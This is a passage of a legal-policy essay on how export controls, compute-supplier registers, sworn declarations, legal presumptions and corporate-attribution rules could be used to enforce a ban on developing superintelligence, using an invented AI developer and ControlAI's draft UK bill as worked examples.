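The United States has already applied catch-all controls to AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers chips and services used to train models for companies based in China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. A supplier may need a licence if it knows the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The licence requirement can apply to selling chips to a foreign data centre, handing over chips already abroad, and any "support" from an American person or company.

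The rule on support matters most for cloud computing, because a customer can rent a chip without anyone exporting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) explains that section 744.6 covers Americans who assist activities of concern, even when no controlled item is involved.

A supplier of chips to an AI developer has to consider what model the chips will train and how that model will be used. The bureau therefore gave companies practical signs to look for. In *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, the law firm Wiley reports that suppliers should give extra scrutiny to data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts would power some 7,000 of them, which could complete a training run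 of 10^26 operations in about seven months. The threshold therefore identifies data centres that could train a frontier model, but it does not indicate what the model would be for. In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement*, Hughes Hubbard expects the bureau to use the guidance in future cases.

The surrounding rules have changed repeatedly. The guidance came out on the day the bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of chip controls (WilmerHale, *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused*, 2025). The published regulations still contained a red flag from that rule about cloud companies that help foreign customers train very large models. In September 2025 the bureau added a red flag for customers with owners on the Entity List, then suspended it in November for a year.

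### Clause 12 of the UK bill

Clause 12 of ControlAI's draft would require suppliers of computing power to monitor AI developers in a similar way. The home secretary could designate large suppliers as "regulated resource providers". Each would have to keep a register of its customers, how much computing power they receive, and what they want it for, "so far as is known to the provider". It would also have to report its total capacity and the share going to each customer that receives more than a set proportion. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report if it knew or suspected that a customer was using its resources in connection with an offence.

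A supplier that failed in these duties without a reasonable excuse would face a civil penalty. Anyone who gave false information to conceal something could go to prison for up to two years.

The draft has two weaknesses that export lawyers would notice. It has no rule against self-blinding, so a provider that never asks its customers about their purpose could comply by leaving that column of its register blank. The home secretary would have to publish guidance on what should raise suspicion, which might encourage providers to ask, but a plain duty to ask would be better. A developer could also stay below the reporting threshold by splitting its order. If the threshold were 10% of a provider's capacity and four providers had 50,000 chips each, the developer could rent 4,000 from each, or 8% of capacity, and have 16,000 in total. Officials would find the pattern only if they asked for all four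 registers.

"Suspects" is a low standard in English law. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), a money-laundering case, the Court of Appeal held that a person suspects something if he thinks there is a more than fanciful possibility that it is true. British banks and other businesses file more than 800,000 reports of suspected money laundering a year, far more than the police can investigate closely.

### A cloud provider's decision

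Suppose the UK bill is in force and the example developer asks a British cloud provider for 16,000 H100 chips for three months. That is enough for another run of 10^26 operations. The developer says the chips are for training its next coding model.

The provider enters this in its register and looks for warning signs. The UK government's *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help* tells exporters to consider what their goods can do as well as what the customer says, and to be wary of orders larger than the stated use requires. This order is not obviously too large for a coding model. The same guidance lists strict site security and excessive confidentiality as warning signs, but both are normal at an AI company. The slogan "superintelligence for everyone" is more worrying.

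On the invented figures used earlier, a very large training run and work on automating research together raise the probability that a developer is pursuing superintelligence from 20% to 31%. That is hardly a high probability, so the provider could probably accept the order under the American standard. Under clause 12, it might well have to report the developer once training began, since 31% is much more than a fanciful possibility. But the initial 20% is too, so unless courts insisted on facts about the particular customer, the provider would have to report every large AI developer it served.

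Now suppose the developer's head of infrastructure mentions on a call that a third of the chips are for the automated researcher. The provider has a specific reason for suspicion, because automating AI research can itself be an offence under the draft. It should ask whether people approve the research plan before each important stage. If the developer names the scientist responsible and shows some of her approvals, the provider can reasonably accept the order and keep the evidence on file. If the developer refuses to discuss it, the provider should expect to make a report.

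The draft does not say whether the provider may keep supplying the chips after it reports. A provider that does so risks a charge of recklessly facilitating superintelligence. The draft would reduce liability for people who help to expose someone else's offence before they are under investigation, but the details would depend on later regulations. It also gives the home secretary no clear equivalent of the "is informed" letter. A suspension notice can go only to someone who has broken the law or is likely to, which may not describe a provider that has just reported its customer. Parliament could fix this by letting officials order a supplier to stop without accusing it of anything.

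### What suppliers cannot see

The DTI, then the UK's trade department, acknowledged in older guidance that exporters will "very often" not be in a position to know or suspect that their goods could be useful for such weapons. A cloud provider has the same difficulty. It can measure how many chips a customer uses, and perhaps tell whether the customer is training a model or serving users, but it normally cannot read the customer's research plans. It also cannot see how much product revenue a developer gave up for research, which was the most informative indicator in the earlier calculation.

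If the provider refused customers based on the evidence it does have, most of those it turned away would be lawful. If 20 of 100 large customers were pursuing superintelligence, then on the same figures about 17 of them would both carry out a very large run and work on automating research, but so would about 38 of the other 80. A provider that refused all 55 would be wrong about more than two-thirds of them.

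It might refuse them anyway. At $2 per chip per hour, the example developer's order is worth about $70 million. For a provider with worldwide turnover of $100 billion, the maximum fine for facilitating superintelligence would be $10 billion, so even a 1% chance of that fine would be an expected loss of $100 million, more than the order would bring in. Refusals would hurt smaller developers most, because they have less to offer a supplier worried about fines and cannot afford to build their own data centres.

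The largest developers can build their own data centres, and then no cloud provider sees how they are used. The draft partly covers this case by defining a resource provider to include anyone who "controls" computing power in the UK. A developer with its own data centre could have to declare its capacity, but nobody else would report what that capacity was for. The company that sold it the chips would know the size of the order but little about what happened afterwards. Some cloud companies also have a stake in the developers they serve. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so they would lose money if they reported one of these customers and the government then stopped its work.

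Export controls also generally exempt published research. The US regulations do not apply to most published information or to fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, and the UK government exempts software and technology in the public domain. However, the University of Cambridge warns that UK controls may cover teaching if a tutor has reason to suspect that a student intends to use the knowledge for weapons of mass destruction. A researcher who publishes a cheaper way to train models ordinarily needs no licence and has no customer whose intentions could be checked. If better algorithms account for much of the recent progress in AI, as Anthropic's scientists believe, some of the most important advances towards superintelligence could reach every developer without passing through a supplier.

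## Sworn declarations of purpose and shifted burdens of proof

A regulator that cannot learn a developer's aim from the developer's suppliers could ask the developer to state it under oath, and a legislature could make it a crime to lie in that statement. A legislature could also create a rebuttable presumption, under which courts would treat a guilty aim or a dangerous risk as proved by a fact that officials can measure, such as the size of a training run, unless the developer showed otherwise. Both measures would save prosecutors some work, though a sworn declaration would save them less than it seems to.

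### Making it a crime to lie about a training run

The United States already has a suitable offence in *18 U.S. Code § 1001*. Anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction faces up to five years in prison in most cases, even if the statement wasn't made under oath. A statement is material if it could influence an official's decision, even if it didn't. The Department of Justice traces the section to a statute of 1863 and quotes an appeals court calling its terms "very broad".

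Section 1001 can cover a person's lie about their own reasons for acting. In December 2001 the businesswoman Martha Stewart sold her shares in the drug company ImClone the day before it announced bad news. She told investigators that she and her broker had already agreed to sell if the price fell below $60. Prosecutors never charged her with insider trading, but in 2004 a jury convicted her of lying about the sale, and she spent five months in prison. The main witness was the broker's assistant, who testified that he had told her ImClone's founder was trying to sell his own shares.

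Stewart's jury had to decide what an assistant said on the telephone. But suppose the example developer declares that it is not trying to build superintelligence. To prove the declaration false, prosecutors would have to prove that the developer is trying to build it, which the ban would already require them to prove. The declaration would still help them in smaller ways, such as by tying the company to a legal definition on a particular date, so that it could not later say it had used the word "superintelligence" loosely.

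The federal perjury statute for court and grand jury proceedings doesn't require prosecutors to prove which of two sworn statements is false if they cannot both be true. A legislature could extend this rule to AI developers who swear one thing to the securities regulator and the opposite to the AI regulator. But a witness has a defence if he believed each statement when he made it, and a company could say that its plans had changed between the two statements.

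The penalties would also do little to deter a developer with a secret project from lying. Clause 19 of ControlAI's draft sets a maximum sentence of two years for false information, while the maximum for pursuing superintelligence is life, so a guilty developer would rather lie than confess. Clause 19 also covers only information that people provide under clauses 12 and 13, and doesn't mention false explanations to inspectors, the officials most likely to ask what a project is for.

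### Officers who sign for their companies

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material false statements, and that they have set up internal controls to bring important information to their attention. An officer who certifies a financial report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 for doing so wilfully.

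A signature proves little about what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty in connection with a $2.7 billion accounting fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

The internal controls would be more useful in AI. Before certifying the purpose of a training run, a cautious executive would make each project leader sign a statement about their part of it. Investigators could then compare those statements with the work.

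### A declaration for the example developer

Suppose the example developer wants to do a second run of 10^26 operations and must first file a declaration. A reasonable draft might contain these statements.

| Statement | What investigators could check it against |
|---|---|
| 1. We will use about 16,000 H100 chips for three months. | Cloud invoices and chip records |
| 2. The run is for general-purpose research and development. | Nothing useful |
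| 3. The model will replace our present coding model within six months. | Budgets, customer contracts and, later, whether the company released it |
| 4. The attached list contains every capability target in our internal plan. | The internal plan |
| 5. The automated-researcher team will use at most 5% of our computing power, and a named scientist will approve each stage of its work beforehand. | Usage records and dated approvals |
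| 6. We will stop if the model passes the attached hacking test. | Test results and the training record |
| 7. Nobody directing this project intends it to lead to superintelligence, as the Act defines it. | Messages and testimony |

Statement 2 would be true of almost anything an AI company does. It would cover both a training run that improves a coding product and one meant to produce superintelligence, because both are general-purpose research.

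American courts are reluctant to punish answers like that. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had had one for about six months, but did not mention the personal account he had held for nearly five years. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because the lawyer should have noticed the unresponsive answer and asked again. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Court held that a statute on false statements to financial institutions does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Clause 19 of the UK draft does cover misleading information, but prosecutors would have to prove an intention to conceal.

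The form should therefore require the company to declare as little as possible about its purpose and as much as possible about the facts from which a court would infer it. Statements 3 to 6 do this. If the company leaves a target out of the list in statement 4, prosecutors can prove the lie by comparing the two documents, without showing why anyone wanted the target. But they would have proved no offence other than the lie.

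### Making people confess on a form

Statement 7 raises a constitutional problem in the United States, because an honest developer with an unlawful aim would have to confess. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), a Connecticut man did not register for a federal tax on people who took bets. Nearly every state had made gambling a crime, and the tax authorities had to let state prosecutors see the names of those who registered. The Supreme Court held that the government could not punish him for failing to register.

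A duty that applied to every developer of large models would be easier to defend than one aimed at gamblers. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Court upheld a law requiring drivers to stop after an accident and give their names. The law applied to all drivers, and most accidents are not crimes. Statement 1 resembles giving a name after an accident, whereas statement 7 is closer to registering as a gambler. Statement 5 could be either, because automating AI research may itself be an offence under the UK draft.

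Congress could promise not to use an honest declaration against the person who signed it. It made a similar promise to people who register firearms, and the Court accepted it in *Freed*, a case about hand grenades. Prosecutors could still charge a person who lied, but they could not use a truthful declaration as evidence of that person's aim.

The privilege lets a person stay silent but not lie. In 1951 Hugh Bryson, a union president, swore that he was not affiliated with the Communist Party. Federal law then required this oath from the officers of any union that wanted the labour board's help. A jury convicted him under section 1001. He later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court held in 1969 that even if it was, that would not excuse a deliberate lie.

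Under the rule in *Hale v. Henkel*, American companies cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination, even when one person owns and runs them. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the president and sole shareholder of two small companies had to hand over their records, even if doing so might incriminate him. Prosecutors could not tell the jury that he personally had produced them. The example developer would therefore have to file a declaration even if its chief executive refused to sign. It would have to find someone who could answer from its files without self-incrimination, and that person might know very little about what the company's leaders wanted.

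English law differs in letting companies, too, claim the privilege against self-incrimination. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), inspectors had compelled Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of Guinness, to answer questions about a takeover. The European Court of Human Rights held that his trial was unfair because prosecutors had used his answers against him. Clause 25 of ControlAI's draft lets inspectors demand explanations, and a person who refuses without a reasonable excuse could go to prison for up to two years. Clause 37 lets prosecutors use what the inspectors learn. Parliament would need to limit the use of compelled answers, or judges would probably exclude them.

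### The EU's presumption about capability

The EU's AI Act uses a presumption that doesn't depend on the developer's aims. Under Article 51, officials presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act treats such a model as a systemic risk. Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

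Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model reaches the threshold, or once the provider knows that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model is still classified as having systemic risk.

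If the example developer's model performed poorly on tests, the developer could use the results to contest the classification. Proving that it had wanted only a coding product would not help. The Commission can also classify models that fall below the threshold, which is sensible because the size of a training run is a poor guide to a model's abilities. The presumption is fairly uncontroversial because its main consequence is more regulation rather than prison.

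In the United States, the Future of Life Institute has proposed a presumption of negligence for harms caused by advanced AI systems, with strict liability for the most advanced ones. Under this proposal too, a court would not have to decide what the developer wanted, but the presumption would apply only after a system had caused harm.

### Goods from Xinjiang

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act contains a much harsher presumption. Since June 2022, US customs officers have had to presume that goods involve forced labour if they were made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region or come from companies on an official list. That list had 144 entries in the Department of Homeland Security's report to Congress, *2025 Updates to the Strategy to Prevent the Importation of Goods* (2025). An importer can overcome the presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between the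 civil and criminal ones.

The law shifts the burden because customs officers can't get the evidence themselves. *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that state-imposed forced labour is hard to uncover through audits and inspections, and that nobody can interview Uyghur workers freely. On this point, the comparison favours a presumption in AI, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence of its own plans.

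The official figures do not show how often importers overcome the presumption, because they combine two kinds of release. Importers can accept that the Act applies and prove that there was no forced labour, or they can argue that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company, in which case the presumption never arises. The law firm Troutman's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) reports that customs stopped about 7,325 shipments in the 2025 fiscal year and released about 6.5% of them, or roughly 475, so the share that overcame the presumption was at most about 6.5%.

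It may have been close to zero. The Dispatch's *The Big Oversight Flaw for the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* reports that in the first six months, customs stopped about 2,200 shipments and released just over 300, each after the importer showed that the Act did not apply. No importer had even asked for a review under the "clear and convincing" standard.

McAllister, Akers and colleagues (2026), in *New Compliance Tools*, give later totals of 17,651 shipments detained and 10,959 refused between the start of the 2025 fiscal year and April 2026. Customs changed its counting method in January 2026, so these figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

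The low success rate does not prove that the presumption is nearly always right, because rebutting it can mean documenting every supplier back to the raw materials. McAllister and colleagues warn that a gap for even one supplier can undermine the whole request. Many importers don't try. In a 2023 survey that CSIS cites, 45% of the companies that had a shipment stopped sent it to another country. An AI developer facing a similar presumption in Britain might train its model abroad, since clause 38 of the UK draft does not cover activities carried out wholly outside the country.

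According to McAllister and colleagues, affidavits are also unlikely to satisfy customs officials, and so are redacted or untranslated records. The Act's main success has been getting companies to keep better records. But CSIS also reports that the largest Chinese makers of solar panels set up separate production lines for the American market. An AI company could similarly keep one well-documented project for inspectors and another for itself.

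### How clause 8 would prove recklessness

ControlAI's draft uses presumptions to help prosecutors prove recklessness, which requires a substantial risk and an unreasonable response to it. Clause 8(2) presumes the substantial risk if a developer's activities resulted in, or were materially connected with, a material improvement in a precursor skill. Clause 8(3) covers the developer's response. Failure to take precautions that ministers had prescribed is enough to establish reckless disregard "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", provided the failure occurred at the time of the alleged offence and was materially connected with the risk.

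Suppose ministers require developers to filter hacking material out of their training data, but the example developer's filter misses a large collection of it, and the next coding model is much better at breaking into networks. The prosecutor can establish the substantial risk under clause 8(2) by proving the improvement, and recklessness under clause 8(3) by proving that the filter fell short. If the defence has no evidence to the contrary, the engineer responsible could face life in prison, whereas the penalty for the same faulty filter under clause 13 is only a fine.

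Clause 8(3) of the draft allows evidence to the contrary, but clause 8(2) does not mention it, so a prosecutor could argue that the presumption of risk is conclusive. A court would probably reject that argument, but Parliament could prevent it with a few extra words. The draft also defines a "material" improvement only for the purposes of clause 13, so in a trial under clause 8, each side's expert could use a different measure.

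Clause 8(2) also depends on hindsight. If a model unexpectedly becomes good at hacking, the court presumes that the work carried a substantial risk all along, even if no test could have revealed that risk beforehand. The court must separately consider how foreseeable the risk was, which would help a careful company.

### How far courts let legislatures shift the burden

The US Supreme Court decided two important cases on presumptions in June 1979. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen*, police stopped a car and saw two large handguns in a 16-year-old girl's open handbag. Under New York law, a gun in a car was evidence that everyone in the car possessed it, and a jury convicted all four occupants. The Court upheld the convictions because the jurors were free to reject the inference, and because joint possession was more likely than not on these facts. If jurors must accept a presumption,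 the fact that triggers it must be enough to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Under the invented figures used earlier, a very large training run alone gives only a 23% probability that the developer is pursuing superintelligence. That is too low to support even an optional inference, which jurors may reject. The run, automated research and forgone revenue together give 69%, which might support an optional inference but not one that jurors must accept.

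The other case, *Sandstrom v. Montana*, concerned intent directly. David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but denied doing so purposely or knowingly. The judge told jurors that the law presumes a person "intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". The Court unanimously overturned the conviction because jurors might have thought Sandstrom had to disprove his intent. So a judge could not tell jurors that the law presumes a company with a very powerful model meant to build superintelligence.

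Congress could avoid the problem by leaving the developer's aim out of the definition of the offence. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state define murder as intentional killing and require a defendant who wanted the crime reduced to manslaughter to prove that he acted under extreme emotional disturbance. A statute could similarly forbid unlicensed training runs above a certain size and allow developers to be acquitted if they proved that theirs were harmless. But the offence would be close to strict liability, which American judges dislike when the penalty is severe.

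Canada's Supreme Court rejected a presumption about purpose in *R v Oakes* (1986). Police found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash. Under the drug statute, anyone who possessed a narcotic faced a sentence of up to life unless he proved that he did not intend to sell it. Oakes said the oil was for his own use and the money came from a workers' compensation cheque. The court held that possessing a small amount of a drug has no rational connection with an intention to sell it. A training run of 10^26 operations may not be small, but companies with aims other than superintelligence also need runs of that size.

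European human rights law is more flexible. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a man collected a trunk at a Paris airport, thinking it held food from relatives in Zaire, but it held 10 kg of cannabis. French customs law presumed that anyone who possessed smuggled goods was responsible for them, and he had to pay a fine. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. It allowed such presumptions if states keep them "within reasonable limits" that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. The French judges had considered his explanation before rejecting it.

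The House of Lords applied that test to two British statutes in *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004). Sheldrake was drunk in charge of a parked car. The Lords held that it was fair to make him prove that he was unlikely to drive it, because he knew his own plans and the maximum sentence was short. The other defendant faced up to ten years in prison for belonging to a banned terrorist group. The second statute gave him a defence if he proved that he had joined before the ban and had taken no part in the group's activities since. The Lords decided by three votes to two that he only had to raise some evidence of this defence, and prosecutors would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

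Clause 8(3) of the superintelligence draft seems to impose only this lighter burden. If the example developer produced tests showing that its filter had worked well, prosecutors would have to prove recklessness in the usual way. Clause 22(2), the defence for individuals who took part innocently, is more vulnerable because it requires them to "show" that it applies. Read literally, it would let a court imprison an engineer for life even if the jury thought she might well be innocent. English judges would very probably read it as they read the terrorism statute.

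## Whose intent counts as the company's

Before a company can declare its purpose on a form, it has to work out whose purpose counts. Suppose the example developer's chief executive sincerely talks about building superintelligence but leaves the research to others. The head of research is planning the automated researcher to save time and salaries, and has no particular interest in superintelligence. The product teams want a better coding assistant. The board has approved only a research budget.

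Nobody here both wants superintelligence and runs the work that might lead to it. Whether the company is guilty therefore depends on attribution, the rules for deciding whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. ControlAI's draft of the UK bill has no attribution rule, so a British court would use the general one. Other countries have quite different rules.

### One guilty employee

The American rule is the simplest. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction after its managers paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. The Court held that companies may be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents" (quoted in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*). An employee's intent counts as the company's only if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. According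 to *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026), prosecutors must also prove that at least one employee satisfied every element of the offence, including its mental state.

That employee need not be senior, and may even have disobeyed instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Oregon threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local tourism association. His managers had told him at least twice not to take part in the boycott, but a federal appeals court still upheld the company's conviction. So if one engineer at the example developer steered training runs towards superintelligence, believing that the company would profit, the company could be guilty even if every manager had told her to stick to coding.

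The chief executive's aim would count too, but only if he acted on it, because wanting superintelligence is not a crime. Asking the board for the research budget might be enough. If American law also made it a crime to pursue automated research, as the UK draft does, prosecutors could convict the company through its head of research without using the chief executive's speeches as evidence.

### Adding up what employees know

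Large companies divide work so finely that sometimes no employee knows enough to be guilty. The leading case on this problem is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals at the time. A jury acquitted McDonough and two head tellers but convicted the bank.

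The trial judge had told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The First Circuit approved this instruction, reasoning that a company could otherwise plead innocence because no single employee had put the information together.

The same reasoning could apply to the US bill's ban on systems that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. One engineer at the example developer might know that a model can design experiments, another that it can train its successors, and a third that nobody checks its work. A court could treat the company as knowing all three facts, even if the engineers had never met.

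But failing to file the reports was a crime only if the bank did it wilfully, and the ruling is less clear on that point. Nyquist and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, think the court relied on one head teller, who had allegedly chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The court did mention her, but it also said jurors could have found "flagrant indifference" in bank staff's failure to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. That reasoning would let prosecutors prove a company's fault without finding a guilty employee, though flagrant indifference is closer to recklessness than to purpose.

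Later courts have mostly refused to combine different employees' intent to establish a company's. A federal judge in Pennsylvania wrote in 1990 that "specific intent cannot be aggregated". In 2015 a judge in California allowed charges against the utility Pacific Gas and Electric to proceed after prosecutors told a grand jury that it could consider the actions of all the company's employees together. At the trial, however, he told jurors that the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. In 2025 senior Justice Department officials said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they could also charge an individual.

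I think the courts are right to treat knowledge and intent differently. Three people who each know a third of a fact together know all of it, but a chief executive who wants superintelligence and a scientist who wants cheaper experiments do not together have a plan to build it.

### From the directing mind to senior managers

English courts traditionally asked whether the guilty person was the company's "directing mind and will", which usually meant a member of the board. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price and then ran out of the cheap packets. The House of Lords held that the shop's manager did not count as the company, so Tesco could blame him as it would an outsider.

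Under the test, a company could escape liability even for its chief executive's crimes. In 2018 the High Court refused to revive fraud charges against Barclays over money it had raised from Qatari investors. Lord Justice Davis held that the bank's chief executive was not its directing mind for those deals, because the board had not given him full authority over them. On that reasoning, if the example developer's board had approved only a budget, its chief executive's intent might not count as the company's.

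*Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* loosened the test in 1995. Two investment managers at a Hong Kong fund company had bought a large stake in a New Zealand business without telling the board. The company had a duty to disclose the stake once it knew of it, and did not. Its lawyers argued that the company did not know, because neither the board nor the managing director did. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, disagreed. Lord Hoffmann said judges should ask whose knowledge the particular statute was meant to cover, since counting only the board's knowledge would reward boards for paying no attention. Worthington's *Agents Behaving Badly* (2015) treats this as the one question that all attribution rules try to answer. For a ban on building superintelligence, the people who run the research would be the natural answer.

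Parliament has since written a broader rule. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company was guilty of certain economic crimes if a senior manager committed them while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to every offence from 29 June 2026, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding, managing or organising "the whole or a substantial part" of the company's activities. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) adds that this depends on a person's real influence rather than their job title.

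The example developer's chief executive qualifies, and so would a head of research who ran a large part of the company. A manager who ran only the automated-researcher team might not. In the declaration imagined earlier, that team would use at most 5% of the company's computing power, and a court might not consider its work a substantial part of the company's activities. Clause 17 of ControlAI's draft has a better definition, which includes people with a significant role in running a substantial part of "the relevant activities", but the draft uses it only for sentencing.

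Section 250 is harsher than the American rule in one respect, because it applies even if the manager did not mean to benefit the company. Good compliance procedures are not a defence. If the head of research secretly pursued superintelligence against the board's orders, the company could still face a fine of 10% of its turnover. Prosecutors could not offer it a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a company pays a penalty and reforms itself to avoid a trial, because those are available mainly for economic crimes. Slaughter and May reported in May 2026 that nobody had brought a case under the 2023 version of the test, so its limits are uncertain.

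### Culture and systems

Under section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code, a company has the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly" authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove this through the board or a senior manager. They can instead show that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law.

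A chief executive's speeches could matter a great deal under this rule. Courts consider whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably believed that a senior manager would have approved. An engineer who had heard the chief executive promise superintelligence at every staff meeting would have good reason to believe that, even if the chief executive had never heard of her project.

The legal scholar Eric Colvin argues that a company's culture can supply an intention that no employee had. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, a guide for practitioners, rejects his view with the example of a crane driver who breaks safety rules and kills a fellow worker. If the company had neglected safety, it could be guilty of manslaughter. But if murder did not require that the driver meant to kill, nothing would distinguish it from the company's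 manslaughter. The guide also admits that the section may not cover ulterior intentions, meaning aims beyond the act itself, though it concludes that the section should cover them. Training a model *in order to* build superintelligence involves an aim of this kind.

The Australian law professor Elise Bant would look for a company's intent in its systems, policies and practices instead of searching for a guilty employee. She calls this theory "systems intentionality". Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, compares a company to a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but repeatedly produces pancakes. If the cook changes nothing, we should conclude that he means to make pancakes, unless he can prove it was a mistake.

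Two High Court of Australia judges used similar reasoning in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college whose students paid with government loans removed safeguards that had stopped unsuitable or unwitting people from staying enrolled until their fees fell due. The court found this unconscionable even without evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer, according to Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*. But this was a civil case under consumer law, and a criminal court might be much less willing to make a company prove its mistake.

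Bant's theory would work well for automated research. If the example developer let its models choose their own experiments and gave bonuses to teams that removed human approvals, that system would show that the developer intended to automate research, whatever its managers said. The theory would work less well for superintelligence. Bant distinguishes intending to run a system from intending to bring about its results. Everyone knows what a pancake recipe makes, but nobody has yet followed a recipe for superintelligence, so watching a company carry one out would not show what it expected to get.

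Justice Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people, whereas Justice Gordon said that a system may "develop organically as a practice". Bant sides with Gordon, because Edelman's narrower wording could let executives plead ignorance of practices that developed at lower levels of the company.

The table shows how each rule would apply to the example developer if every country had made it a crime to pursue superintelligence and a separate crime to pursue automated AI research, and if both crimes required proof of purpose.

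| Rule | Pursuing superintelligence | Pursuing automated research |
|---|---|---|
| US, any employee | Guilty if the chief executive acted on his aim, for instance by asking for the budget | Guilty through the head of research |
| US, pooled knowledge | Not guilty by this route, because pooling does not prove purpose | Not guilty by this route, but prosecutors would not need it |
| English directing mind | Guilty only if the chief executive acted on his aim and had full authority over research | Probably not guilty |
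| UK section 250 | Guilty if the chief executive himself committed the offence | Guilty if the head of research runs a substantial part of the company |
| Australian Criminal Code | Guilty if someone committed the offence and the company authorised or encouraged it | Probably guilty |
| Systems intentionality | Doubtful | Guilty if the research system is designed to run without human approval |

### When executives answer for the company

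A company's conduct can also be attributed to the people who run it. In the Australian case, the college's acting chief executive was liable too, because he knew the essential facts.

American courts have gone further for food and medicine. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president for shipping mislabelled and adulterated drugs, although nobody had proved that he knew about them. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees was prosecuted over a rat-infested warehouse in Baltimore. The Court held that an executive is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, though he can argue that he was powerless. Lawyers call this the responsible-officer doctrine.

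Park's fine was $250. The doctrine applies to strict-liability offences with light penalties, and even the three-month prison sentences that two egg producers received over a salmonella outbreak were controversial. The doctrine would suit a law that requires a licence for large training runs and imposes modest fines on executives who let unlicensed runs go ahead. It would be a poor basis for the 20-year sentences in the US bill, which, according to Reason, requires at least recklessness anyway.

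### Clause 22 and the junior researcher

Clause 22 of ControlAI's draft combines something like the responsible-officer doctrine with a broad rule on accomplices. It treats an individual as having also committed another person's offence if they are "wholly or partly responsible" for it or take part in activities that "constitute or contribute to" it. "Person" includes a company, so if the example developer were guilty, its staff could be as well. Even the directors who approved only a budget arguably contributed.

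English law ordinarily requires an accomplice to intend to help with the crime. Clause 22(1) mentions no mental state. The accused's lack of guilty intent comes in only through the defence in clause 22(2), which has three parts:

- they had no intention of taking part in activities that would or might amount to, or contribute to, an offence;
- they could not reasonably have known that they were doing so; and
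- they took all reasonable steps to make sure that they were not.

The accused needs all three parts of the defence. Judges would probably require her only to raise some evidence of it, but prosecutors could still defeat it by disproving any one part.

A researcher two years out of university might write software that detects failing training runs. The coding team and the automated-researcher team both use it, and she has never seen the roadmap. Her work would still have contributed to automating research. She could honestly deny the first part, that she intended to take part in an offence. The second part is harder to deny, because it requires only that she could have known her work *might* contribute to one, and she could probably have worked that out from the company's slogan.

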